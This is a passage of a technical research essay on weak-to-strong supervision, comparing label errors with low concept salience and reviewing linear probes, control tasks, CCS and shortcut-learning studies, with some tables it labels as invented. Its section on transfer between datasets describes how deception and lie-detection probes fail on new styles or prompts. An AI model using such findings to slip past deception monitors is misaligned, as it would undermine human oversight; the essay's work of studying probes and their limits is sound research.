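The next step is to vary the number of errors, for instance by using none, half, all and twice the number found in the audit. If the errors are responsible, PGR should fall steadily as their number rises. Plotting PGR against the number of errors also helps when the audit is uncertain, because researchers can read off the effect at both ends of the audit's confidence interval. They can then vary the number of labels to separate random errors, which more labels should average out, from errors the model can learn to imitate.

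Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used much of this design on an ordinary task. Their model sorted synthetic customer messages, for example by topic or urgency, and reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 2,818 cleanly labelled examples. They added either random label errors or errors that always replaced an answer with the one that models trained on clean labels most often confused with it.

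| Share of wrong labels | Kind of error | Training examples | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | 2,818 | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random | 2,818 | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random | 2,818 | −8.7 |
| 20% | Confusable answer | 2,818 | −7.4 |
| 20% | Random | 1,413 | −5.6 |

At the same error rate, the patterned errors did more than twice as much harm as the random ones. The team estimated that the 2,818 examples were as useful as about 1,100 clean ones when 20% had random errors, and about 455 when 20% had patterned errors. Random errors also did more harm when there was less data. The team did not test patterned errors on the smaller set, so the table cannot show whether more data would have reduced their harm too.

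They also compared the injected errors with real disagreement. Answers from a language model of another family differed from 3.5% of the test labels, and in 16 of 33 multiple-choice cases they matched the wrong answer that the injected pattern would have used. If the training labels had errors at that rate, the trained model would lose about 0.1 points from random errors or 1.3 from patterned ones. Label errors were therefore probably not what limited this model. A safety study could use an audited error rate to make the same estimate.

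These figures come from one training run per condition, without human labels or a weak supervisor. Two runs on the same clean data disagreed on 9.5% of test items on average, so each condition needs several runs. Khan and Misri point out that a smaller dataset gets fewer training steps if the number of epochs is fixed. They repeated two of the small-dataset runs with as many steps as the full dataset gets, and accuracy rose by 1.9 points in each, which was within the noise. A weak-to-strong study should include the same check, because extra steps also give the student more time to copy errors.

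The results might look like this for a safety task with a PGR of 20% (all numbers invented).

| Labels on the clean task | PGR | PGR with twice as many weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 60% | 59% |
| Random errors at the audited rates | 50% | 56% |
| Copied error pattern | 25% | 23% |

The copied error pattern accounts for 35 of the 40 points of PGR difference between the two tasks, while the same number of random errors accounts for only 10. If the copied pattern had reduced PGR only to 50%, the audited errors would explain a quarter of the difference, and low salience would be a more likely explanation for the rest. The three accuracies used to calculate each PGR are especially important here, because added errors also make the supervisor less accurate.

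The clean task can still differ from the safety task in ways that affect recovery. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, argue that a student learns difficult patterns mainly from examples that also contain an easy one, because the supervisor labels those examples reliably. In their synthetic experiment, adding such examples hardly changed the supervisor's accuracy but greatly improved the student's. If the clean task had many more such examples than the safety task, the injected errors would look less harmful than they would be in the safety task.

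Even a close match between the two scores shows only that the label errors could have caused the low PGR. If harm is less salient to the student than a dangerous subject, the student might have had the same score with perfect labels. The arithmetic experiment cannot rule this out because it does not measure how the student represents harm.

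## Using probes to find out what the model already represents

A linear probe gives more direct evidence of what the student already represents, because training the probe doesn't change the model. The probe ceiling is the probe's accuracy on new replies after it is trained on the best labels available. The strong ceiling comes from training the whole model, so it may also reflect things the model learned only during that training.

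### Training the probe

1. Label the data as well as possible, ideally by adjudication, and divide it into training, validation and test sets. Keep all replies to the same prompt in one set.
2. Save the activations from every layer at the last token (word or piece of a word) of each reply, where the model has processed the whole text.
3. Train a logistic regression on each layer, with several strengths of penalty on large weights. Choose the layer and the penalty by their validation scores.
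4. Score the chosen probe once on the test set.
5. Repeat the procedure with shuffled or arbitrary labels, and with a classifier that sees only the text.

The validation labels need to be clean too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets and flipped up to half of the training labels. In several other experiments they chose the type of probe by validation score, but here the validation labels contained the same errors, so they set the types in advance.

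A high validation score is not enough to choose a layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. A validation set for harm should therefore include rewordings that change the answer but keep the subject.

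### Checking what the probe has learned

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to tag each word in a sentence with its part of speech. In the control task, each distinct word had the same arbitrary tag everywhere it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

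| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The network was hardly better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Smaller probes, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights could improve selectivity. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off inputs during training, did not do so reliably.

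A safety study can adapt this control by giving each subject an arbitrary label, for example by labelling every reply about painkillers "harmful" and every reply about knives "harmless". A high score means the probe can easily identify the subject. Another control shuffles the real labels among replies on the same subject. A probe can still learn from the shuffled labels that replies about poison are usually harmful, but not which of those replies are harmful. If a probe trained on the real labels does much better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it has picked up something about harm beyond the subject.

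*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used both controls on a different problem, where the nuisance feature was a state's position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes beat the control that shuffled labels within each position, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average. Shuffling all the labels at once is a cruder check that should bring the test score down to chance. If it doesn't, information has probably leaked between the training and test sets.

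Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the arbitrary tags in control tasks create an unnatural task that a pure memoriser solves best. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, prefer to measure how many bits it takes to encode the labels given the activations, which accounts for the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy. The control within each subject is still useful for a safety study because it tests a specific competing feature.

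The text-only classifier also shows how much of a probe's score can be reached without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated this baseline for several well-known probes by training classifiers on short sequences of characters and words. On two datasets of true and false comparisons between numbers, the text alone gave an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a truth probe's high accuracy on those datasets is very little evidence that the model represents truth. But when Garg trained the text classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to chance, while the published truth probes reached 0.97. This gap is much better evidence that the model represents truth.

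### Probes before and after weak training

Burns and colleagues used probes to measure how training with weak supervision changes what a model represents. The table shows average test accuracy on a subset of their language tasks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model, trained on reference labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on reference labels | 78% |
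| Finetuning on reference labels | 82% |

Finetuning on weak labels closed 6 of the 10 points between the first probe and full finetuning. The 78% probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's answers, so the student's activations contained information about the right answer that its answers did not fully reflect. Burns and colleagues connect this to earlier work on competing features, in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well.

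The result also shows that a low probe score is weak evidence that a concept is absent. The probe on the original model reached only 72%, yet the same model reached 82% after finetuning. The concept may have been present in a form that a linear probe could not detect, or finetuning may have taught the model part of it. The probe also used only the final layer, and another layer might have given a higher score.

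The comparison covers ordinary language tasks but not reward modelling, where recovery was worst. It also lacks a model finetuned on the same inputs with uninformative labels, so some of the 6 points could have come from practice with the task format. The 78% probe needs reference labels, so it is useful as a diagnostic but not as a way to train models without good labels.

On a safety task, researchers could train one probe on the model before weak training and another afterwards. If both probes do well but the student does badly, the student still represents harm but has learned to base its answers on something else. If the second probe does much worse than the first, weak training has made the concept harder to read. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found signs of this drop in probe accuracy on ordinary tasks. Flipped labels did the most damage in sentiment analysis,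 where probe accuracy also fell furthest below that of a model trained on clean labels.

### Probes trained on weak labels

If a model already represents the right concept, a probe trained on weak labels might extract it, because a simple classifier has less capacity than a whole network to copy the supervisor's errors. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the strong model. The team used the supervisor's labels to train two kinds of probe on the strong model's activations at layer 16 of 32. One was a logistic regression, and the other gave each example the average label of its 50 nearest neighbours.

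They used the probes in three ways:

- as classifiers in their own right
- as filters, dropping the 10% of training examples where the probe disagreed most with the weak label
- as relabellers, training the student on the probe's predictions in place of the weak labels

All three did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training across 21 datasets, although they occasionally beat it on individual ones. Changing the layer, the number of neighbours or the penalty did not improve the results. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already be close to eliciting everything the model knows about these tasks.

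That is possible, but these experiments don't establish it, because none of the probes was trained on reference labels. Without such a probe for comparison, a poor result could mean either that the activations did not contain the concept in linear form or that the weak labels steered the probe away from it. Burns and colleagues' 78% result suggests that some readable information can remain unused after ordinary training, at least in larger models. The datasets also provide little evidence about moral concepts. Three of the ETHICS datasets had to be left out because even the small supervisor had an AUC above 0.999, so high that the examples may contain a superficial clue.

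A better test of whether a probe has copied its weak supervisor's errors is how often it agrees with the supervisor on new examples that the supervisor gets wrong. Agreement with the weak labels during training doesn't prove copying. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) describes conditions in which a linear student fits every weak label and still classifies new examples almost without error.

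Better evidence that readable concepts help on safety tasks comes from *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained 154 versions of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B, saved at different points in pretraining, on preferences about harmlessness or helpfulness. The labels came from a supervisor model of about a billion parameters. The earliest versions failed to beat their supervisor, but later ones succeeded. For Pythia on harmlessness, the accuracy of a linear probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in the trained models' performance. It also predicted performance better than pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

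However, the students in this study were also linear classifiers on a frozen model, so they differed from the probes mainly in their labels. This makes a strong correlation between them less surprising than it sounds. Some of the models had also barely begun to learn. The study makes it plausible that a student needs a readable concept of harm to recover well, but not that having one is enough.

### Transfer between datasets

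Since 2025, many researchers have tested probes for truth or deception on kinds of data the probes weren't trained on, and the probes often fail. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets about factual correctness. On a fourth, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, which is below chance, although a new probe trained on that dataset reached 0.99.

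A probe's failure to transfer does not mean that the concept is absent. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an example in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on sycophantic answers, or on lies told where the situation called for lying, failed on ordinary truth and falsehood, with AUCs as low as 0.28, but a probe trained on all the types together did well on every one. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar result on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest replies. On the part built from questions about hazardous knowledge, standard deception probes missed the lies, and only a probe trained on the benchmark detected them.

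Researchers should estimate the probe ceiling by training a probe on clean examples of the safety task itself, because a general "honesty probe" borrowed from another study may give a ceiling that is far too low. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of prompt used to produce honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Some probes that their developers had presented as deception probes were in effect lie detectors.

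Successful transfer can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a lie probe trained on one of three topics (geography, science or history) had an AUC of 1.0 on the other two. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have detected only the difference between the prompts. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles raised the average AUC to about 0.98, even on styles the probe had not seen.

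*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that linear probes recognised dangerous sequences of actions by AI agents more reliably than the outputs of guard models, which are models trained to flag unsafe content. This is some evidence that models have a concept of harm, but it doesn't show how easily weak labels would elicit it.

### Correcting the score for label errors

Even a good probe will look mediocre if the test labels are noisy. If a share e of yes-or-no test labels is wrong at random, the earlier formula for measured accuracy can be turned round:

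true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a harm probe scores 81.5% and an audit finds that 15% of the labels are wrong. The probe's true accuracy is (0.815 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 95%. A perfect probe would score only 85% on these labels, so this one is close to the maximum.

The correction is sensitive to the error rate. For the same score, the true accuracy would be 89% at an error rate of 10% and 99% at 18%. At 20% the formula gives an impossible 102.5%, which would suggest that the audit overestimated the errors or that the probe had learned to predict some of them. The correction also increases sampling error. With 1,000 test replies and an error rate of exactly 15%, the 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 92% to 98%.

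If the label errors follow a pattern, the correction can be badly wrong. Suppose again that the probe scores 81.5% and 15% of the labels are wrong, but that the probe agrees with 60% of the wrong labels because it has learned the pattern in the annotators' errors. Its true accuracy is then 78.5%, but the correction gives 95%. Adjudicating a random sample of the test replies would reveal the discrepancy by showing how often the probe agrees with wrong labels.

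The correction also doesn't undo the effect of label errors on the probe's training. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or not. Three language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the original label on 25%. Measured against the majority vote, a probe trained on the original labels was about as accurate as those labels. A much simpler classifier, which used a single feature extracted from the activations, had similar accuracy overall but did considerably better on the disputed sentences, so it seems to have copied fewer of the errors. But some of the disputed labels may have been right, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of labels.

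### Reading high and low ceilings

Suppose a probe trained on adjudicated labels judges 88% of replies correctly, while the supervisor gets 70% and the student 73%. If the probe also beats the text-only classifier and the shuffled-label control, the model represents something close to harm, so a missing concept cannot explain the student's low score. Low salience could still explain it, as could errors in the weak labels that the student can imitate. The probe was never trained on the weak labels, so its accuracy does not show what a student would learn from them.

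A low ceiling leaves more explanations open:

- The model may lack the concept.
- The labels may be wrong or follow another definition.
- The probe may have used the wrong layer or too few examples.
- The input may not contain the answer.
- The model may represent the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

A concept can look badly represented until researchers change the labels, as happened with a model trained on the game Othello. According to Garg, a linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, lower than the 0.80 from a simple baseline that took account of who had placed each disc but ignored later flips. When researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 0.99, because the model represented the board relative to the current player.

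Researchers who suspect that a model encodes a concept non-linearly can use a small neural network as a second probe, but it needs the same controls. When Hewitt and Liang tested probes on linking related words in a sentence, a small network scored 92.3% and their simplest probe scored 89.0%. The network also scored 93.0% on arbitrary links, so its advantage may have come from memorising.

A probe's score is limited by how much information the input contains, which matters when comparing scores between tasks. Garg trained small models to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, then moved them to noisier data. A probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. But the best possible score from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline (78% before and 82% after). A harm probe could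 likewise score lower than an arithmetic probe if many replies omit the context needed to judge them.

### From presence to salience

A probe ceiling, the accuracy of a probe trained on clean labels, measures whether a concept is present in the activations, however small its effect on them, because the labels identify the concept during training. Suppose a dangerous subject shifts one activation by 10 units and harm shifts another by only 1, with very little noise in either. A probe trained on clean harm labels can put a large weight on the second activation, ignore the first and score almost perfectly. It would score just as well if the two shifts were swapped. A method without labels that picked out the largest difference between replies would find the subject in the original case and harm in the swapped one.

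A concept that a probe can read may not affect what the model writes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined two small language models, using probes for toxicity or truthfulness. Switching off the parts of a model that influenced only the probe made the probe's score fall sharply but hardly changed the output. Switching off other parts changed the output in every case but barely affected the probe.

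Comparing probes trained on clean, weak and no labels comes closer to measuring salience. All of them should use the same layer, inputs and test set, and the test set needs plenty of replies where judging by subject and judging by harm would give different labels. Another probe, trained on clean labels randomly flipped to match the weak labels' accuracy, shows how much the number of errors hurts performance, apart from their pattern. The accuracies in the table are invented.

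| Clean labels | Clean labels with random flips | Weak labels | No labels | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 87% | 85% | Harm is readable and salient, and the weak labels are adequate. If the student does badly, its finetuning may be at fault. |
| 90% | 88% | 72% | 85% | Harm is salient, but the weak labels contain imitable errors. |
| 90% | 88% | 87% | 55% | Harm is not salient without labels, but the weak labels are enough to pick it out. |
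| 90% | 88% | 72% | 55% | The weak labels contain imitable errors, and low salience may make them worse. |
| 62% | 60% | 58% | 55% | The probe ceiling is too low to diagnose salience. |

Training a probe without labels can find a direction in the activations, but it doesn't identify which end means "harmful". Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end scored better. That choice raises even a random probe's average score above chance, so random directions are a necessary baseline. They also trained supervised probes on the same data as upper bounds. Their unsupervised probes often followed a more salient competing feature.

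EleutherAI points out that a stronger penalty on large weights biases a probe towards whatever is salient in the activations. Researchers could therefore compare salience by keeping the labels clean, raising the penalty in steps and seeing when accuracy on harm starts to fall. If it falls at a much lower penalty than accuracy on the subject does, harm is probably the less salient of the two. The activations need the same scaling throughout, and both probes need the same number of labels, or the comparison will partly reflect those differences.

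If a probe trained on weak labels and a probe trained without labels both flag harmless replies about drugs, dangerous subject matter is probably salient in the model and rewarded by the weak labels. Probes on a fixed model cannot show how much of the failure comes from salience and how much from label errors, because they vary neither the model's representation of harm nor the pattern of errors.

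## Changing a concept's salience while the labels stay fixed

To test whether low salience causes a low PGR, researchers can make the concept more salient, train the student on the same weak labels and see whether PGR rises. If PGR on the harm task rises from 20% to 60%, the weak labels, errors included, were good enough to train a much better student. If PGR stays at 20%, either label errors are limiting the student or the change didn't make harm more salient. Researchers would have to measure salience separately to tell which.

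### Measuring salience

A concept's salience has to be measured independently of how well a student recovers it, preferably before the weak-to-strong training begins. Otherwise, "low salience" would be another name for a low PGR and could not explain it.

| Measurement | Sign of high salience | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without examples | The model judges the concept well from a prompt alone | Knowledge, and the wording of the prompt |
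| Examples needed | A few clean labels are enough | Difficulty, and anything new the model learns from the examples |
| Concept found without labels | An unsupervised method settles on it first | The method, the layer and the prompt |
| Contest between two features | A model follows it when both features fit the labels equally well | How strongly each feature appears in the texts |

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven of their language tasks. Most models did badly when prompted with no examples or with five correctly labelled ones. On many of the tasks, the largest models did about as well with five examples as with finetuning, which suggests that these concepts are easy to elicit from very large models. However, similar questions had probably appeared in the pretraining data, and Burns and colleagues expect this to help prompting more than finetuning. Prompting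 could therefore score lower on a harm task with unfamiliar questions, even if harm were just as salient.

The number of examples needed depends on more than salience. Mallen and Belrose found that 1,024 clean examples did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while ten were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92%. GPT-4o mini's training may have made this test especially easy for it. Large training sets can also add knowledge. When Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, finetuning on clean labels improved more than the label-free methods did, probably because the larger runs taught the model something new.

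A better version of this test starts with examples that fit two features equally well, then adds disambiguating examples, which fit only the intended feature, and counts how many the model needs before it uses that feature. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) did this with versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, using a grammatical feature and a superficial one. Versions with more pretraining needed fewer disambiguating examples. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched to the grammatical feature when between 0.3% and 1% of the examples were disambiguating.

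### When an easier feature beats a better one

A model's use of a feature depends on how well the feature predicts the labels and how easily the model can extract it. These two properties are hard to separate in most real datasets. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated them with synthetic data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Each input combined a core feature, which gave the right label 90% of the time, and a shortcut, which was never more accurate than the core feature and usually less. They multiplied the shortcut's signal in the input by various amounts. This made the shortcut easier to extract, or more "available", without changing the labels or how well either feature predicted them.

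When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was the worse predictor. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively weak in linear models. Similarly, an image classifier relied more on the colour of a circle than on the colour of a square when the circle covered more of the picture.

Hermann and colleagues measured the bias relative to the best possible classifier, because some use of a shortcut can be correct. Likewise, if replies about poison are harmful more often than replies about cooking, a good student should give the subject some weight when judging harm. Low salience of harm is a problem only when the student gives the subject more weight than the evidence justifies.

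Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, also varied the evidence. In their synthetic task, a small network read sequences of ten numbers. The competing feature was always the presence of a 2, and at first occurred in exactly the same sequences as the target feature. The researchers then replaced some of the training data with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the target feature. All labels were correct throughout.

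The effect of counterexamples depended heavily on how difficult the target was. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, the network kept relying on the 2 even with a large share of counterexamples. Error-free labels therefore don't guarantee that a model will learn the intended concept.

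Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with pretrained language models and 20 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They measured in advance how easily each model could extract each feature, using the number of bits needed to encode that feature's labels. The easier the target was to extract relative to its competitor, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. This measurement avoids the circularity because it does not use the model's success on the ambiguous task. But the correlation doesn't prove that easier extraction caused the better learning. Lovering and colleagues suggest testing that by first training a model on a related task to make the target easier to extract.

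A measure of availability can unintentionally reflect how well a feature predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the true label. A safety study should therefore compare the salience of harm with that of dangerous subjects on replies where the two are uncorrelated.

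### What unsupervised methods find first

A method without labels must get its concept from the model's activations and the prompt. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced one of the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), to find which statements a model represents as true.

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
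2. Save the model's activations for both versions, and normalise each group so that the answer word itself stands out less.
3. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the answer is true, by minimising the loss below.

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0.

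Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that truth is not the only property that minimizes the loss. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention a drug, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the property holds, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, so the loss cannot distinguish "true" from "mentions a drug". The proof shows only that such a solution exists. Which solution training reaches depends on what is prominent in the activations. This dependence is a serious flaw in a truth detector, but it makes the method useful for comparing salience.

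Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. With an ordinary prompt, unsupervised methods sorted the reviews into positive and negative quite well. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Two simpler methods, which look for the largest differences or for clusters in the activations, sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

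A more realistic version added a character, Alice, whose opinion of each review was randomly positive or negative. The methods again predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times for the effect to be as clear.

In a third test, the prompt described only Alice's habits. Alice sorted short texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced this pattern on new texts about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic. A competing feature can affect probes even when it isn't a visible word in the text, but the effect then seems weaker and less consistent.

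Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the model still represented the right answer. The inserted text had only changed which feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues add that the "Alice" feature may be simpler than a representation of anyone's beliefs. The probe could be detecting only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

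The label-free method of Wen and colleagues has the same limitation. In a version for larger datasets, the model labels every example, the researchers divide the examples into groups, and the model relabels each group after training on the others. Many concepts could produce labels that are consistent with each other in this way, so Anthropic says the method cannot elicit skills that are not salient to the pretrained model. Repeating the test on poems about the sun with the preference named in the prompt would show how much of that failure came from leaving it out.

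### Mathematics with a distraction

The mathematics experiment by Canavan and colleagues is the cleanest test of salience on a realistic task. Llama 3.1 8B received a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. The researchers chose at random which solution got the distracting feature, so the feature did not indicate which one was correct.

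| Added feature | What changed | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A sentence in the prompt reported that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution | More than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The chosen solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | The chosen solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present | Within 2 points |

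The methods included prompting with no examples, prompting with labels the model had produced itself, CCS, and a probe trained only on whether one number was larger than another. The researchers also combined methods, for example by training a probe on both the CCS loss and the easy number comparisons. Combining methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

Label noise is a very unlikely explanation for these losses. The problems have definite answers, and the researchers knew which solution they had altered. The comparison also uses the same problems, model and methods throughout.

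It is less certain that the three losses rank the features by salience. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the professor was more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, but they inferred this from the losses themselves. A separate measurement, such as an unsupervised probe's agreement with each added feature, would make the explanation less circular. Some of the 10-point loss may also come from reasonable trust in the professor rather than salience. A person who was unsure of the arithmetic might sensibly follow the professor's remark without knowing that this professor was right only half the time. A remark that the professor liked the handwriting in one solution would be a better control, because it would draw attention to a solution without giving a reason to believe it.

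### Political statements and online comments

Canavan and colleagues then used datasets that already contained competing features. One of these, LIAR, is a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political stance. The researchers kept the statements the same and changed only the prompt, which asked the model to judge either a claim that the statement was left-wing or a claim that it was factually correct.

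Every method's predictions matched the stance labels more often than the correctness labels when the prompt asked about stance, and nearly every method's still did when the prompt asked about correctness. The exceptions were methods that combined many principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most.

Running the test in both directions can reveal a preference for one concept regardless of which one the prompt asks about. The team also did this with Civil Comments, using one prompt that asked whether a comment was toxic and another that asked whether it was sexually explicit. With the prompt about explicit content, every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except one matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was prompting with the model's own earlier labels.

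The labels here are much less certain than in mathematics, because a fact-checker's verdict on a political statement and a label for stance both involve judgement. Toxicity labels are even less certain, since audits have found many disputed ones in Civil Comments. Random errors in the correctness labels would lower every method's measured accuracy on correctness but would not make the predictions follow stance, so the LIAR finding that predictions follow stance is fairly robust. On Civil Comments, the same annotators' habits could affect both labels, so the comparison is harder to interpret.

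Missing knowledge is another possible explanation for the result on LIAR. An 8-billion-parameter model may easily identify a statement as left-wing but lack the knowledge to tell whether its unemployment figure is right. A supervised probe on the same statements gives a rough upper bound on what the model represents. Another useful test would keep only statements whose facts the model can state correctly when asked directly. If the methods still followed stance on those statements, missing knowledge could not be the reason.

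Canavan and colleagues did not test finetuning on the target task or any weak-to-strong method. Weak labels might be enough to overcome the preference for stance on LIAR, but these experiments don't show how accurate the labels would need to be.

### Contests between harm and other features

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a project that used an automated research system from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes closer to the weak-to-strong setting because it includes finetuning. The researchers trained classifiers on texts in which two features always occurred together. For example, every text in one class was code with Spanish wording, and every text in the other was English prose. They then tested this classifier on Spanish prose and on code with English wording, and found that it had learned to separate the classes by language.

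They ran 1,326 contests between 37 features, mostly with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and gave each feature a strength score similar to a chess rating:

lead of feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The lead is in log-odds, averaged over the two kinds of test text. A lead of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of feature A. The scores also predicted the winners of contests that the researchers had left out when calculating them, for 92.4% of pairs with finetuning and 96.5% with linear probes. Strength therefore does more than restate a single result, which answers much of the worry about circularity.

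Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest features, which is unusually direct evidence that safety concepts can have low salience. This evidence does not depend on noisy human labels, because one language model wrote each text to have specified features and another checked that it did.

Recognising a lie takes knowledge, so a small model might have ignored lying because it could not detect it. The researchers therefore made the lies absurd. One text blamed the tides on clockwork engines that an "Emperor Neptune VII" had installed under the Atlantic. A model trained to tell emotional lies from unemotional truths still grouped this unemotional lie with the truths because of its flat tone. Intensifying the feature a model had favoured less shifted the finetuned models towards that feature by 3.7 log-odds units on average, enough to reverse many close results but not the decisive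 ones. The same change shifted the probes by only 0.22.

Safety features, especially the one for harmful advice, were stronger in a 27-billion-parameter model, so low salience may be less of a problem for large students than the small model's results suggest. The write-up's author thinks at least one of its conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The texts are synthetic, and in real data a competing feature rarely matches the labels perfectly.

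The probes and the finetuned models often relied on different features. Which feature a probe relied on depended mostly on how far each feature shifted the average activation, while finetuning was also highly sensitive to small cues such as a single planted word. A study that finetunes its student should therefore measure salience with finetuning too, and treat a probe's ranking as a rough guide.

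### Making a concept more salient

Training a model on relevant text without labels is one way to raise a concept's salience. In earlier work, a language model trained on online reviews came to represent sentiment prominently. Burns and colleagues applied this idea by first training some reward-modelling students on the text of the conversations, which raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also used reference labels to choose the best checkpoint, PGR reached about 30% to 40%.

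Burns and colleagues used every reply, including those human raters had ranked worst, so the text did not directly reveal which reply was better. However, some replies may have come from people or stronger models, and could have taught the student something about good answers. The result shows that PGR on preferences can rise without any change to the preference labels. But Burns and colleagues did not measure whether the intended concept became more salient, so the reason could be greater salience, new knowledge or both.

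Putting examples in the prompt is a cheaper method. Mallen and Belrose put two weakly labelled examples before each training example to remind the model of the task. The table shows average accuracy on three ordinary language tasks at several budgets, where each clean label costs $1 and each weak label costs 10 cents.

| Labelling budget | Share of weak labels | Ordinary finetuning | With two examples in the prompt |
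|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

The best mix of weak and clean labels was the same with and without the prompt, so the gains did not come from better training labels. Most gains were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest gain was 5 points, when all the labels were weak.

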